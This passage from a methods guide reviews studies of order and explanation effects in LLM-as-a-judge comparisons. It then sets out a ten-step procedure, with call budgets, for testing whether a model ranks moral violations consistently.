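*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared direct verdicts with verdicts given after a brief explanation. Explaining first made the probabilities more extreme. When GPT-4o chose between two answers from MT-Bench, the average standard deviation of its verdict fell from 0.114 without an explanation to 0.012 with one. A probability read after one explanation therefore mostly reflects that explanation's conclusion. To estimate how often the model would choose each option, the evaluator has to sample a new explanation for each verdict.

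They also measured how far the verdicts from the two orders differed, both as a mean absolute difference and as a mean squared difference.

| Judge and dataset | Absolute, direct | Absolute, explained | Squared, direct | Squared, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.037 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.329 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.193 |
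| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.355 | 0.312 | 0.172 | 0.174 |

The two measures are equal when every difference is either 0 or 1. GPT-4o came close to this on RewardBench when it wrote an explanation first, reversing its verdict almost completely on about 8% of pairs and hardly changing it on the others. Without an explanation, the average difference was the same size but came from milder shifts. Averaging over orders is more informative for these than for two near-certain answers that contradict each other.

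Combining the probabilities from the two orders before picking a winner worked better than picking a winner in each order and then combining the verdicts. With explanations and ties allowed, it raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, but GPT-4o's only from 88.1% to 88.4%. When the judge could not answer with a tie, intransitive triples on MT-Bench fell from 23.4% to 4.0% for Llama and from 2.6% to 0.7% for GPT-4o. Part of this fall comes from the way triples are counted, because two contradictory verdicts combine into a tie and some patterns with ties count as intransitive.

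Newer models that reason at length are still sensitive to order on hard comparisons. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,858 pairs of experiment designs that differed mainly in one planted flaw, and asked which design was sounder. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly in 66% of single presentations, but it answered correctly in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Its verdict therefore changed with the order for about 46% of pairs, since a pair it got right in only one order counts half toward the first figure and not at all toward the second. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, about one verdict in six changed. These rates are higher than they would be on a random sample, because the researchers had removed pairs that a panel of models solved in both orders. Each model also usually answered only once per order, so some of the changes are random.

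A comparison still needs to be run in both orders even when the model explains its choice well. When Opus 4.6 chose the flawed design in one order but not the other, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time.

### A complete procedure for moral rankings

The steps below are for a researcher who wants to know whether a model ranks moral violations, using six blocks of seven wrongs.

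1. Decide what will count as a ranking before collecting any answers. Weak stochastic transitivity within each block is a reasonable minimum. Because the measures can disagree, choosing one afterwards would let the researcher choose the result.

2. Decide whether the model will reason. If the question is about a model that people use with reasoning switched on, sample complete replies, since first-token probabilities may not predict them. Otherwise use token probabilities, and check that the two answer numbers hold nearly all of the probability.

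3. Run a pilot on two pairs from each block, including pairs that look close, in both orders and with some identical repeats. If identical prompts disagree as often as swapped ones, the study needs more replies. The pilot answers can count towards the main study if the prompt does not change.

4. Choose between one order and both. With 126 pairs, use both even if b looks stable, because the saving is small and a single wrong verdict can create or hide a cycle. With thousands of pairs, a single-order correction is defensible if b varies much less than the preferences that matter. Keep a random 5% of pairs in both orders as a check.

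5. Send each prompt in a new conversation and store the displayed order with the answer, because estimating b requires it.

6. Spend extra calls on every pair that is close or flips, under a rule fixed in advance. Rechecking only the pairs that form cycles would remove cycles that arose by chance without finding those that chance had hidden. For a model with token probabilities, the extra calls should use new wordings, because repeating a prompt returns almost the same numbers.

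7. Average the two log-odds for each pair within each block, and compute the arithmetic mean as well. Keep the blocks separate at this stage, because an average over blocks also mixes different sentences.

8. Test each order and both averages for transitivity, then look for cycles in which no verdict flips. A symmetric order effect cannot explain those.

9. Reword the sentences in those cycles, and in a random selection of triples without cycles. If a cycle disappears, its cause was probably the wording. If the ranking fails to predict the reworded answers, it describes particular sentences rather than the acts.

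10. Report the results by order and by average, as set out for tests of transitivity, together with the flip rate, the variation in b and the number of replies per prompt. For claims about principles such as loyalty or fairness, base the uncertainty on the six blocks and not on the number of replies. Liu and colleagues treat all judgments of the same prompt as one cluster for a similar reason. A hundred replies about one sentence measure that sentence more precisely, but they add no evidence about other violations of the same principle.

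With token probabilities, the main study takes 252 calls, one for each order of its 126 pairs, and repeating it with every sentence reworded takes another 252. Without token probabilities, a researcher could collect ten replies per order for all 126 pairs, then 90 more per order for the closest third. That comes to 10,080 calls, compared with 25,200 for 100 replies per order on every pair.
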